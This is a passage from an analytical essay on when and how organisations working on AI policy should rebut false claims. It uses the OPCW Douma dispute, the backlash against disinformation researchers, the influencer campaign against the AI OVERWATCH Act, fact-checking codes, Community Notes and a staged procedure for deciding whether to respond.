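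Two months later, someone leaked an assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector who thought the two gas cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. WikiLeaks then published internal documents in which a second inspector complained that managers had left doubts out of the mission's reports. Russia and critics of Western policy in Syria presented the leaks as proof of a cover-up.

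The OPCW first answered in full in February 2020, after an inquiry into the leaks. Its director-general, Fernando Arias, said that the two inspectors "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence". He stressed that Henderson had not been a member of the fact-finding mission, and that the second inspector had left before it did most of its analysis. These points were relevant, but readers learned more from them about the men than about what was wrong with their arguments. José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general, was among those who called on the organisation to hear the inspectors out.

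A much better answer followed in January 2023, from a separate OPCW team with the power to identify those responsible. The team examined the claim that the attack was staged, as well as the path of the cylinders and the damage to the buildings. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people whom the team had identified. By then, nearly five years after the attack, many people had made up their minds.

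Russia and Syria rejected this report too. But the OPCW, unlike the ICRC, can work without their trust. It makes decisions by vote, and in April 2021 its members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, over other chemical attacks. If the OPCW had kept silent to preserve the accused government's confidence, it would have had to abandon its main task. An AI evaluator that depends on a company's permission may have to speak as cautiously as the ICRC, while one that has access by law can report what the company would like to deny.

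### The backlash against disinformation research

An organisation that calls a false claim "disinformation" accuses somebody of intending to deceive. In the United States, the word also reminds many conservatives of attempts to have posts removed from social media, and some disinformation researchers have suffered badly because of that association.

Before the 2020 election, the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, and several partners tracked false claims about voting and reported some of them to social media companies. By their own count they reported 4,832 web addresses, and the companies removed, restricted or, most often, labelled about 35% of them. In 2023 critics told Congress that the partnership had got 22 million tweets flagged as misinformation. That figure was in fact the number of tweets about misleading stories that the researchers had collected for analysis after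 the election. Stanford's researchers published a correction that March, but a Republican-led House committee subpoenaed the university, and activists sued the researchers. By June 2024 the group had lost its founding director, its research manager and most of its other staff. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the group and said that funding was running out. The legal costs reportedly ran to millions of dollars.

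The critics argue that government officials may not use private companies or universities to suppress constitutionally protected speech, and that some officials tried. This argument does not depend on the figure of 22 million. In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the Biden administration had repeatedly pressed his company to remove posts about COVID-19, including humour and satire. The critics add that people who police misinformation make mistakes about what is true. For several months in 2021, Facebook removed posts that said the virus was man-made. A later Stanford project on vaccines listed true stories of side effects among the material that might make people hesitate to be vaccinated, though its researchers denied wanting platforms to remove these stories.

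The courts have not settled the dispute. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the people suing the Biden administration had not shown a close enough link between the officials' pressure and the removal of their own posts, and it did not decide whether the officials had broken the law.

When Trump returned to office in 2025, the critics gained control of the government. That April the National Science Foundation, a large public funder of research, began cancelling grants for work on misinformation. On 23 December the State Department barred five Europeans from the country. One was Thierry Breton, who as a European commissioner had warned Elon Musk about EU rules on harmful content shortly before Musk interviewed Trump on X. The other four, who had no official power, were Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, which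 rated news sites for advertisers, and the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the five of trying to coerce American platforms into punishing American opinions.

European governments condemned the bans. Ahmed, a permanent resident of the United States, sued, and on 25 December a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining or deporting him. The free-speech argument for the bans is strongest against Breton, who spoke as a regulator, and much weaker against people who published reports and lobbied, because a government that punishes them for that is doing what the critics had accused the previous government of doing.

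An AI organisation that publishes a correction without asking anyone to remove anything has a good answer to free-speech critics. Many of them quote Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1927 that the remedy for falsehood was "more speech, not enforced silence", and a rebuttal is more speech. But only publishing corrections will not make an organisation safe, because a hostile official may not care about the difference between correcting a claim and asking for its removal. A group with federal grants or foreign staff in America has more to lose from such an official than a group with neither, even if both publish the same accurate correction.

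## Writing a rebuttal that takes no side on policy

Careful wording can leave a fair-minded opponent with little to object to, though it won't protect a correction from an official who is looking for a fight. The January 2026 posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act are a good case to practise on because they mixed claims anyone could check with opinions about presidential power. The posts also looked coordinated, though nobody has proved who was behind them.

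### What the posts claimed

On 14 January President Trump formally approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The next morning Brad Parscale, who once managed Trump's campaign, told his 725,000 followers on X that Democrats were lying to House Republicans about the Act. Model Republic collected similar attacks from a dozen conservative accounts, all posted within about 27 hours. An account called Fight With Memes wrote that the bill was "sponsored by a long list of degenerate Democrats". The activist Laura Loomer called it "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight" and warned that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, could "greenlight" chip sales to China if his party won the next election. Reuters reported that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, reposted one of the attacks and added "Correct".

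The falsity test puts these claims in different classes.

| Claim | Evidence | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats sponsored the bill | Every sponsor at the time was a Republican | False |
| Democrats could use it to approve sales to China | Congress could block a licence but not grant one | False |
| Jeffries would have a veto over sales | Blocking a licence takes a vote of both chambers, and the president can veto the result | Misleading |
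| The bill strips Trump of his authority | It would limit his freedom to allow sales, but the constitutional objection is a legal argument | Partly true |
| Restricting sales helps China | This depends on how Chinese chipmakers respond | Disputed |

The official text, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology* (2025), names Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and six cosponsors, all Republicans. The dated list in PRIA's *AI OVERWATCH Act* shows three more Republicans had joined before the posts appeared. The first Democrat, Gregory Meeks, joined on 21 January, and by mid-May four of the 34 cosponsors were Democrats. An undated rebuttal saying "every cosponsor is a Republican" would therefore have been correct on 17 January but out of date four days later.

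The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the government to notify Congress before approving exports of advanced AI chips to China, Russia and four other countries (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance*, 2025). Congress would then have 30 days to block the export by joint resolution. If Congress did nothing, a sale could go ahead only if the administration had already decided to allow it. The president can veto a joint resolution, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to stop arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

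The posts' claims about presidential power were better supported. The bill would have ended existing licences for these countries and frozen new ones until the administration sent Congress a national security strategy. The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, which weakens the claim that the bill would take away a power belonging to the president, but someone can accept that and still want the president to decide.

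The claim that the bill would help China can also be argued reasonably. Nvidia's spokesman told Axios (2026) that critics of chip sales were "unintentionally promoting the interests of foreign competitors", because customers who cannot buy American chips may buy from Chinese companies such as Huawei. Supporters of the bill answer that Huawei's chips are worse and that China's army would benefit from Nvidia's. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the Chinese government later denounced the restrictions. That makes it hard to see the bill as a favour to Beijing, but it does not show who would gain in the long run.

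### Signs of coordination

Two of the accounts, Joey Mannarino and "Not Jerome Powell", typed "Al", with a lowercase L, where they meant "AI". "Not Jerome Powell" and the third account both used the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners". "Not Jerome Powell" posted last, so its owner could have copied from each of the others. A simpler explanation is that somebody sent all three the same text. Neither explanation requires that anyone paid them.

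The evidence of payment is indirect. Six of the accounts appeared to be linked to earlier campaigns by Influenceable, a firm that pays conservative influencers. The Texas Tribune (2023) had documented how the firm recruited young influencers to defend Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, against impeachment. Tyler Johnston, who wrote the Model Republic article, said he did not know whether Influenceable had organised the posts about chips, and allowed that political allies might have shared talking points without payment. Loomer has denied taking money for her posts. Johnston asked Nvidia, Influenceable and nine of the accounts for comment on a Friday night and published on the Saturday, so they had little time to answer.

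A month later, Johnston used stronger wording. In *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, he wrote that the evidence had "pointed toward a paid political influence operation". The main new fact was that one of the twelve, Gentry Gevers, had been a recruiter for Influenceable, which Johnston conceded was "not a smoking gun".

Others dropped the doubt altogether. Techdirt's *Right Wing Influencers Caught Copy Pasting Identical Rants Against New AI Regulations* assumed hidden funding and asked only which company or country had supplied it. Mast wrote of Nvidia's "paid minions". The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation was more careful, telling readers there was no direct evidence of a paid campaign. That a conservative outlet repeated the finding at all suggests that evidence readers can check, such as a list of sponsors or a shared typing error, can cross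 party lines.

### Did the Midas Project have a side?

Readers had some reason to believe the Midas Project when it stated that it took no position on the Act. Johnston wrote that people could reasonably disagree about the policy, and he treated the claim about presidential authority as a matter of interpretation. Nothing suggests that the group lobbied for the Act.

But The Midas Project has a cause, and says on its petition page that it works to "counter corporate propaganda" and promote responsible development of technology. A Future of Life Institute podcast covered OpenAI's subpoena of the group and how Johnston applies the tactics of animal rights campaigns to AI companies. The group's main investigations of 2026 were about people who attack AI safety or defend the industry. The article on the Act also quoted an economist's praise for the bill, while the only critic it quoted on the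 merits was Nvidia's chief executive, who had a financial interest in selling chips.

The group's funding is harder to judge. It raised some of its early money through Manifund, a site popular with effective altruist donors, where Johnston told a potential supporter that he had about $50,000 in the bank. American charities must publish annual accounts, but most can leave out their donors' names. The notice's claim about this one bill is therefore believable, but it does not make the Midas Project neutral between AI companies and their critics. A better notice would have said that the group campaigns for closer scrutiny of AI companies, named its largest donors, and then said that it took no position on the Act.

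### What happened to the bill

Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reports that the committee approved the bill on 21 January by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. One unnamed source told Reuters that the posts had improved the bill's chances. They may have, but Mast chaired the committee, and Democrats had their own reason to vote yes. They supported the bill after an amendment banned some sales for two years, according to the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026). Before the vote, an advocacy group had also sent Republicans on the committee a fact sheet answering the main objections. Nobody can separate the effect of Model Republic's article from these other influences.

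The House had still not voted on the bill by May. In July Senator Jim Banks, also a Republican, put a different version into the Senate's annual defence bill. The summary in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) describes an 18-month extension of Trump's own ban on exporting the most advanced chips, but does not mention any power for Congress to block individual sales. On 9 December The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final defence bill included the Act and that Congress was likely to pass it within days. Anyone reusing a rebuttal from January will have to check it against the new text, even though the bill has the same name.

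### The rebuttal, written twice

Here is an invented partisan rebuttal. Its charge of payment is one that nobody has proved.

> **Big Tech's paid stooges are lying about the AI OVERWATCH Act**
>
> MAGA influencers are screaming that the AI OVERWATCH Act is a Democratic plot. They say Democrats sponsored it and call it "pro-China sabotage". These are all lies! Big Tech paid them to kill the bill so that it can keep arming the Chinese military, and they were too lazy to fix the typo in their script. The bill takes nothing away from President Trump. Congress must pass it now.

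A neutral version might read like this:

> **Republicans introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block some chip exports**
>
> *17 January 2026.* Representative Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December. All 12 cosponsors so far are also Republicans, and Congress.gov lists their names. A false claim about the bill's sponsors is spreading on X, where one account wrote that it is "sponsored by a long list of degenerate Democrats". Some of the bill's supporters outside Congress are Democrats, including Brad Carson, a former congressman whose group has endorsed it, but they are not its sponsors. The bill would give Congress 30 days to block a licence to export advanced AI chips to China and certain other countries. Congress could not use it to approve a sale that the government had refused. Critics also object that the bill would limit President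 Trump's freedom to allow chip sales, which it would. People disagree about whether Congress should have this power, and about whether selling the chips to China helps or harms the United States. The publisher takes no position on these questions or on the bill.

The neutral version follows the order that 22 researchers recommend in *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, a free guide by Stephan Lewandowsky, John Cook, Ullrich Ecker and colleagues:

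1. Fact. State the truth first, in a few plain words, because many people read no further than the headline.
2. Warning. Tell readers that a false claim is coming, then give it once.
3. Fallacy. Explain how the claim misleads, so that readers can see why it seemed plausible.
4. Fact. Repeat the truth, so that readers finish with it.

The partisan version opens with the false claim and does not say who sponsored the bill. A reader learns that somebody is lying but gets nothing to replace the lie, which is the weakness Johnson and Seifert found in bare denials.

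The order probably matters less than the handbook suggests. In four experiments with about 2,600 people, Swire-Thompson and colleagues compared corrections that began with the fact to those that began with the myth. They concluded in 2021 that giving the correct information was far more important than the format. The better reason to lead with the fact is that other people will quote the headline. Evidence also supports quoting the false claim once instead of leaving it out. In a 2017 paper, Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky found that corrections worked better when they reminded people of the claim, presumably because readers then knew what to revise.

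The neutral version answers Loomer's claim about "greenlighting" sales by stating in the first paragraph what Congress could not do. It does not repeat the claim, which avoids spreading a second slogan. This works only because the answer is short, and a more complicated claim would need its own rebuttal.

Conceding that the bill would limit Trump's freedom makes the correction more accurate and takes away an opponent's easiest reply. The partisan version contains misinformation of its own, because it falsely claims that "the bill takes nothing away from President Trump". Conceding that the bill has Democratic supporters also helps, because a reader who had seen Carson's name among the backers might otherwise suspect the organisation of hiding his support.

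The neutral version leaves out payment and people's reasons for posting. It also leaves out any claim that the account confused supporters with sponsors, since nobody outside knows what its owner was thinking. The signs of coordination are worth reporting in a separate article, with room to describe the typing error and the other explanations for it. If the suspicion of payment turned out to be wrong, the correction about the sponsors would still be accurate.

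It also leaves the value question open, and mentions two sides only on that question. Poynter (2025) made a similar choice when it explained a proposal to stop American states from regulating AI. It quoted Senator Ted Cruz, who thought varied state laws would drive AI development abroad, and a researcher at the Center for Humane Technology, who thought safer AI would win more users. Those are competing forecasts, so quoting both did not create a false balance.

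### Procedures to set up in advance

An organisation also needs standing rules to build an even-handed record. The best model is the code of principles that the International Fact-Checking Network, part of the Poynter Institute, introduced in 2016. Signatories commit to non-partisanship and fairness, to openness about their sources, funding and methods, and to honest corrections. Outside assessors check each applicant against detailed criteria before the network admits it.

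One criterion would exclude many organisations that work on AI risk. Signatories may not advocate or lobby on any policy except transparency and accuracy in public debate. A group that campaigns for AI safeguards could not sign, but it could still adopt most of the rest:

- Publish the criteria for choosing claims before any case arises. An organisation that writes its criteria in the middle of a dispute can fit them to the answer it wants, and opponents will assume that it did.
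- Monitor claims in both directions and keep a public log. Staff who search only for people who call AI risk a hoax will never find the story of the drone that killed its operator. The log should record each claim's exact words, its class and the decision, including decisions not to answer. For a claim that few people have met, the organisation can list the class and the decision at once and add the words later, so that the log does not spread the claim.
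- Disclose funders. The code asks signatories to name every source that supplies 5% or more of their revenue. In a dispute about chips, readers would want to know about money from Nvidia, from its competitors, and from donors who want to slow AI down.
- Ask reviewers from different camps to read the draft. For the AI OVERWATCH Act, one reviewer might favour the bill and another might favour chip sales. Each should answer the narrow question of whether any sentence is wrong or unfair, since they will never agree about the bill.
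- Correct errors openly, on the same page as the original. This has a cost. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag and colleagues found that when news outlets corrected their own mistakes, readers' beliefs became more accurate but they trusted the outlet less. An organisation that hides a mistake may keep that trust for a while, but opponents who find it will have a much better story.

Readers should judge the log by the share of false claims answered on each side, not by the number of rebuttals. Suppose that in one year an organisation finds 30 false claims that dismiss AI risk and 10 that exaggerate it, all of which meet its criteria. If it has time to answer half of each group, it will publish 15 rebuttals of the first kind and 5 of the second. It will have treated both groups alike, though its critics will point to the three-to-one ratio. With a quota of ten each, it would answer a third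 of the claims that dismiss the risk and all of those that exaggerate it. The fact-checkers' code also does not require equal numbers. Under it, signatories must not concentrate unduly on one side, and they should consider the reach and importance of claims.

Rates can also mislead, because an organisation that searches harder on one side will find more there. It should publish its search terms along with its criteria, so that readers who think the terms are lopsided can suggest others.

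### Do such measures win trust across parties?

The code has not persuaded most American conservatives that fact-checkers are impartial. In 2019, more than two years after the code's launch, the Pew Research Center found that 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers tended to favour one side, compared with 29% of Democrats. The survey cannot show whether distrust would have been worse without the code, and probably few respondents had heard of it.

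The code did not protect fact-checkers from a powerful partner either. Meta had paid American fact-checkers to review posts on Facebook and Instagram since 2016, and it required them to be signatories. On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the programme would end in the United States. He said fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created. He published no data to support this. Fact-checkers replied that they had only rated posts, and that Meta had decided what to do with them. The episode is another reason for an organisation to stay out of decisions about removing or hiding other people's posts.

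Corrections can work even on people who distrust their source. In a 2024 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Martel and Rand combined data from 21 experiments with a total of 14,133 participants. Fact-checkers' warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% on average, and by 12.9% among the people who distrusted fact-checkers most.

Meta replaced the American programme with a version of Community Notes, a system that Twitter, now X, had launched in 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X does not simply count the votes. Its basic model predicts the rating that user u will give to note n, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

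μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

The term μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is the user's own generosity. The numbers f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the user and the note, which the model estimates from how people have rated other notes. If the user and the note share a viewpoint, the product of f_u and f_n is positive and raises the predicted rating. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after the model has adjusted for viewpoint. In general, X shows a note only if i_n is at least 0.40.

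As a simplified example, let μ + i_u be 0.3 for everyone, and let f_u be 1 in one political camp and −1 in the other. The first camp rates a partisan note 1.0 and the second rates it 0.1. The model can match these ratings with an i_n of 0.25 and an f_n of 0.45, so X does not show the note. Both camps rate another note 0.8, which gives an i_n of 0.5 and an f_n of 0, so X shows it. If nine-tenths of the raters belonged to the first camp, the partisan note would have the higher average rating, 0.91 against 0.8, but X would still not show it.

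In a survey experiment with 1,810 Americans, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) found that both left-leaning and right-leaning participants trusted community notes more than simple flags that marked a post as misleading. Most of the extra trust came from the explanations in the notes, not from ordinary users having written them. An organisation that explains its evidence can get much of this benefit without running a voting system.

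Requiring agreement between camps did not produce equal numbers of flagged posts from each party either. Renault, Mosleh and Rand reported in *PNAS* in 2025 that Community Notes had marked as misleading 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, although Republicans were not noticeably overrepresented among X's users. The finding covers one platform, and a difference in what volunteers chose to examine might explain part of it. Still, the gap is hard to attribute to raters from one party, because a note appears only if people who usually disagree support it.

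The main weakness of Community Notes is that many accurate notes never appear. Before the 2024 election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, examined 283 misleading election posts for which volunteers had written accurate notes. On 74% of those posts, X was not showing the notes to all users. Raters who will not accept a fact because of their political camp can keep a correction hidden by withholding their approval. Reviewers from opposing camps could do the same to an organisation's rebuttal, so the organisation should publish their objections beside the text but not give any of them a veto.

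## Choosing between silence, quiet action and public rebuttal

Even a carefully worded rebuttal may be the wrong response to a false claim. An organisation can do a lot without publishing anything, and these quieter options usually spread the claim less and pose less risk to the organisation's neutrality.

### Eight responses, from least to most public

1. Monitor the claim. Staff record where it has spread and check again on a fixed date. This costs little, but it can become an excuse for never deciding, so the organisation should write down in advance what would make it act.
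2. Prepare a holding statement, a short factual reply to use if a journalist asks. Pamment, in *RESIST 3*, the latest version of the British government's guide for its communicators, recommends drafting such lines even for low-priority claims. They can go out of date, as a statement about the AI OVERWATCH Act's cosponsors would have done within days.
3. Brief decision-makers privately. This reaches the people who matter without telling anyone else about the claim. A leaked briefing can look like secret lobbying, so the organisation should send the same note to every party and write it as though a newspaper will print it.
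4. Report covert accounts to the platforms, which can remove them without publicity. According to OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026), the people behind the data-centre operation had written a report on building believable Facebook accounts, with backups, and avoiding detection. Facebook's investigators could use that information, and most newspaper readers could not. To avoid the accusations of censorship that Stanford's researchers faced, an organisation should report fake identities and never opinions.
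5. Publish the correct facts without naming the claim. People who have never met the claim do not learn it, but people who believe it may not notice that the facts contradict it.
6. Pass the evidence to a better-placed speaker. When a rumour spread in Britain that people would owe tax on selling their own second-hand things, the tax authority published corrections, and the financial journalist Martin Lewis shared them. An organisation that does this loses control of the wording. If it also hides its part, it is running a small influence operation of its own.
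7. Rebut the claim in public. This can reach the most people and leaves a record that others can cite, but it carries the full risk of amplification and of seeming to take sides.
8. Expose the sponsor. This goes furthest, because it accuses somebody. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* used company filings, among other sources, to show that several people running Leading the Future and Build American AI had worked for one Republican consulting firm, Targeted Victory. Readers can check such links whatever they think of AI policy, but a shared former employer does not show who gives the orders. A mistaken accusation may also end in a libel suit.

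An organisation can do the first four on the same day, and none of them prevents it from speaking publicly later.

### What the published guides recommend

Several public bodies have published guides to making this choice. Pamment, who directs a research institute at Lund University, sorts threats into three levels of priority. UNICEF's *Vaccine Misinformation Management Field Guide* (2021) also uses three levels, based on signs such as how far a rumour has spread and how much people trust the health service. WHO and UNICEF's *How to build an infodemic insights report in six steps* (2023) is for health workers who track rumours during an outbreak. The European External Action Service (EEAS), the European Union's diplomatic service, deals with manipulation by foreign states. Its *Report on FIMI Threats* (2024) lists four kinds of response during an incident: ignoring it, containing it before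 it spreads, minimising its visibility, or redirecting attention to accurate information.

| | If the threat is low | If the threat is high | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pamment | Draft lines for the press but do not intervene | Alert senior staff and prepare a response across government | Government practice and case studies |
| UNICEF | Monitor, and perhaps prebunk | Debunk and enlist trusted voices | Research on corrections, and vaccination campaigns |
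| WHO and UNICEF | Do little or nothing | Act quickly and widely | Consultation with practitioners |
| EEAS | Ignore, or contain at an early stage | Minimise or redirect | 750 recorded incidents |

All four allow some false claims to go unanswered. Pamment tells civil servants not to become an "arbiter of truth", and UNICEF asks staff to consider whether a reply would spread a rumour further and what would happen if they did nothing.

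Pamment and the EEAS disagree about campaigns that few people have noticed. Pamment considers intervention unnecessary or undesirable when a claim has limited circulation, whereas the EEAS lists "early exposure of a network" as a way to contain an incident. The break-even rule supports Pamment when the claim itself is the danger. The EEAS's advice makes more sense for fake accounts, because an organisation can expose them without repeating what they say.

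They also differ on how much the size of the audience matters. In Pamment's scheme, a threat is high priority if it poses a significant risk to the public and is likely to attract media attention. WHO and UNICEF warn against ranking claims by volume. For example, a rumour that refugees cannot get a vaccine may circulate in only one community and still keep that community from being vaccinated. This is closer to the situation of an AI organisation, which has to worry most about a few decision-makers. But WHO and UNICEF also want health authorities to correct widespread, unjustified alarm. During the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016, people in Europe and North America talked a great deal about a danger that was very small there, which encouraged stigma against travellers from Africa. Exaggerated claims about AI may also need an answer because of how people act when they are frightened.

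An AI organisation should be wary of two other recommendations. UNICEF suggests that a debunking can reveal the hidden motives of whoever started a rumour. That mixes the falsity test with the sponsor test, and an organisation should keep the two separate. The EEAS includes getting platforms to remove content that breaks their rules under "minimise". A government may have legal powers to demand this, but an organisation that wants all parties to trust it should go no further than reporting fake accounts.

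These guides give little help with neutrality, because their publishers take sides on the subjects they cover and nobody expects otherwise. UNICEF wants children vaccinated, and the EEAS treats Russian and Chinese operations as hostile.

The evidence behind the thresholds is also thin. Pamment reports that the tax authority's first post about second-hand sales got more than a million views, but views do not show how many people stopped believing the rumour. UNICEF took its format for corrections from *The Debunking Handbook 2020* but offers its risk levels only as an example. WHO and UNICEF revised their manual after consulting practitioners for several months. The EEAS's 750 incidents record what manipulators did, not which responses worked. EEAS (2026) added 540 incidents from 2025, which it described as a selective sample. It conceded that exposure alone does not stop operations, but argued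 that it makes them more costly, especially alongside sanctions and police action.

Unlike the other guides, Carnegie Endowment's *Countering Disinformation Effectively* (2024) reviews ten policies, including fact-checking, counter-messaging campaigns and foreign sanctions, drawing on hundreds of academic papers. For each policy, the researchers assessed how much is known about it, how well it seems to work and how easily it can be scaled up. They described scientific understanding as "mostly meager", and Bateman and Jackson, in *Key Takeaways From Countering Disinformation Effectively*, concluded that there is no best option. The review is a good reason to treat any threshold, whether in the other guides or in the procedure that follows, as a judgement rather than a tested result.

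### An ordered procedure

The procedure has six steps. Any "no" ends the case for a public rebuttal, although quieter responses remain possible.

| Question | If the answer is no | Who decides | What would reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the campaign make a checkable false claim? | Argue openly, or expose a hidden sponsor | A researcher with no part in the policy dispute | A document that settles a disputed point |
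| 2. Could the claim change a decision on which cooperation depends? | Monitor it | The head of policy | A decision-maker repeats the claim, or somebody schedules a vote |
| 3. Has enough of the audience already heard it? | Prepare a statement, report fake accounts, and brief any decision-makers who have heard the claim | The person who runs monitoring | The claim reaches a new platform or the press |
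| 4. Is this organisation the right speaker? | Pass the evidence on | The director | The better speaker declines, or gets it wrong |
| 5. Can it bear the cost to its neutrality? | Publish the facts without naming the claim, or brief all sides | A board member, using criteria published in advance | Silence starts to cost more trust than speaking would |
| 6. Can the answer reach decision-makers in time? | Brief them directly, and publish later for the record | The director | The vote or signing moves |

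The first two steps come before the others because they can save the most work. If nobody can check the claim, its audience does not matter. The third step uses the break-even rule, so its threshold depends on the claim.

Different people decide at different steps because a campaigner who is angry about a claim is a poor judge of whether it is false. Staff need to be able to reach the board member in step 5 within hours, since a board that meets every quarter would decide too late for most votes.

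Time is the last step, but staff should check the calendar at the start because it limits how long they can spend on the other steps. The posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act began six days before the committee voted. An organisation could have spent one day on the first three steps and another on the rest, and still published four days before the vote.

The last column applies after publication as well, so an organisation should withdraw a rebuttal on the day that new evidence undermines it.

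### Two ways to be wrong

An organisation can err by answering a claim that would have faded, or by staying silent until the claim has done its damage. The UN's defenders made the second mistake over the migration compact, when they left much of the campaign against it unanswered until several governments had withdrawn. High stakes can make silence more harmful, but they also make it more harmful to spread a false claim by rebutting it. So believing that AI could kill everyone is not enough reason to answer every false claim.

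Let V be the value of a sound decision. If enough people already know the claim, a rebuttal raises the chance of a sound decision by a. If too few know it, the rebuttal mainly spreads it and lowers that chance by b. Let q be the probability that enough people know it, and k the cost of staff time. The rebuttal is then worth, on average,

V × (q × a − (1 − q) × b) − k.

Suppose a is 0.02, b is 0.01, V is 1,000 and k is 1. If q is 0.25, the part in brackets is −0.0025 and the rebuttal is worth −3.5. Making the stakes ten times larger lowers that to −26. If q is 0.5, the part in brackets is 0.005 and the rebuttal is worth 4. High stakes can therefore justify spending more on a rebuttal only if it will probably help.

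This is useful when people disagree about the stakes. An organisation can work out whether the part in brackets is positive without settling whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 20%, but it needs a good estimate of who has heard the claim.

High stakes are a better reason to find out more. In the example with q at 0.5, if the organisation could learn for certain whether enough people know the claim, it would speak only when they did. Its average result would rise from 4 to 9.5, so the knowledge is worth up to 5.5, more than the rebuttal itself. A survey of 400 randomly chosen readers would provide much of that knowledge. If 12% had heard the claim, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, so even the low end of the range, about 9%, would be above the 6.25% threshold in the first break-even example.

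High stakes do not make the damage to neutrality relatively less important, because an organisation that works on AI risk expects its later advice to concern equally important decisions. They also don't help a neutral organisation decide which side to correct. People who fear extinction can say that everything depends on slowing down, and people who fear Chinese dominance can say that everything depends on speed. If one of these arguments were enough to justify a rebuttal, the other would be too.

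Mistaken silence is easier to correct than a mistaken rebuttal, because an organisation can speak later but cannot make people forget a claim it has publicised. Waiting is therefore usually right while few people have seen the claim and no decision it could affect is near. As the decision approaches, there is less time left to respond, so an organisation that chooses to wait needs to set a date for reviewing that choice.

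### Three campaigns and three organisations

The first two steps concern the claim, not the organisation responding to it, so they give the same answers for a scientific panel like the UN's, an evaluator that needs developers' permission to test their models, and a campaign group that openly wants limits on AI. Most of the differences between the three come from the fourth and fifth steps.

| | Scientific panel | Evaluator | Campaign group |
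|---|---|---|---|
| The Coxon "psyop" charge | Stay silent, but report what surveys of researchers show | Answer only false claims about its own work | Answer in public, admit the planning, and disclose any help it gave him |
| China is behind opposition to data centres | Stay silent | Stay silent | Direct people to independent analysts |
| Democrats sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act | Stay silent | Have the list of sponsors ready if asked | Rebut within a day, and declare its position on the bill |

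Nobody can check whether Coxon really meant what he wrote, so the charge that his alarm was fake does not pass the first step as it stands. An organisation can say that the charge lacks evidence, which is weaker than saying it is false. A narrower version, that hardly anyone at the leading laboratories shares his fear, can be checked, because named Anthropic researchers have described similar views. This version could affect legislators who are deciding whether to take the warnings seriously, and the affair was so well known that there was little risk of a rebuttal spreading the claim further.

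A campaign group could therefore answer the narrower version at once. But if it is a client of DEY., the firm that reportedly booked Coxon's interviews, it should say so or leave the answer to someone else. The panel should not judge one man's motives, but it can include surveys of researchers' beliefs in its next scheduled report. The evaluator should not comment on Coxon either, since he used to work for a company whose models it may want to test. It should be much quicker to answer any false claim that its own results are rigged, even one with a small audience.

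The data-centre operation's own message, about electricity bills, stops at the first step for all three organisations. A related network falsely claimed that someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data, and OpenAI was the obvious organisation to deny it. But OpenAI's *Tech and Tariffs* reported no evidence that the claim had spread beyond X. Under the third step, OpenAI should have kept a denial ready and reported the accounts to X. OpenAI published the report because the operation resembled earlier Chinese campaigns against companies in the rare-earth industry. That is a fair reason to warn other companies, but it could have warned them privately.

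The claim that China was driving opposition to data centres had already reached a cabinet secretary, so the risk of spreading it further was no reason to stay silent. The difficulty is deciding who should rebut it. A campaign group that opposes data centres has an obvious interest in denying the claim, so it would do better to send journalists to Graphika, which had studied the debate for a year. An evaluator has no special knowledge of American protest movements, and some of the companies it tests want to build data centres. A UN panel has neither the mandate nor the evidence to enter a domestic American dispute about China.

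The claim about the AI OVERWATCH Act's sponsors was false and easy to check, but it is less clear how much it mattered. The Republicans on the committee knew that their own chairman, Brian Mast, had introduced the bill, so the claim could influence them only by making them afraid of voters who believed it. That was a real possibility with a vote six days away, which gave a campaign group good reason to answer quickly. If the group supported the bill, it should have said so in the same statement. Mast was better placed to answer than a campaign group, because he was the bill's author and the audience was Republican.

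An evaluator would have gained almost nothing by joining in, because anyone could read the list of sponsors. The panel would have been intervening in one member state's dispute over who had introduced a bill. It might reasonably speak if a legislator in the same debate misquoted the panel's report, because nobody would be better placed to correct the mistake.

### Anthropic's answer to David Sacks

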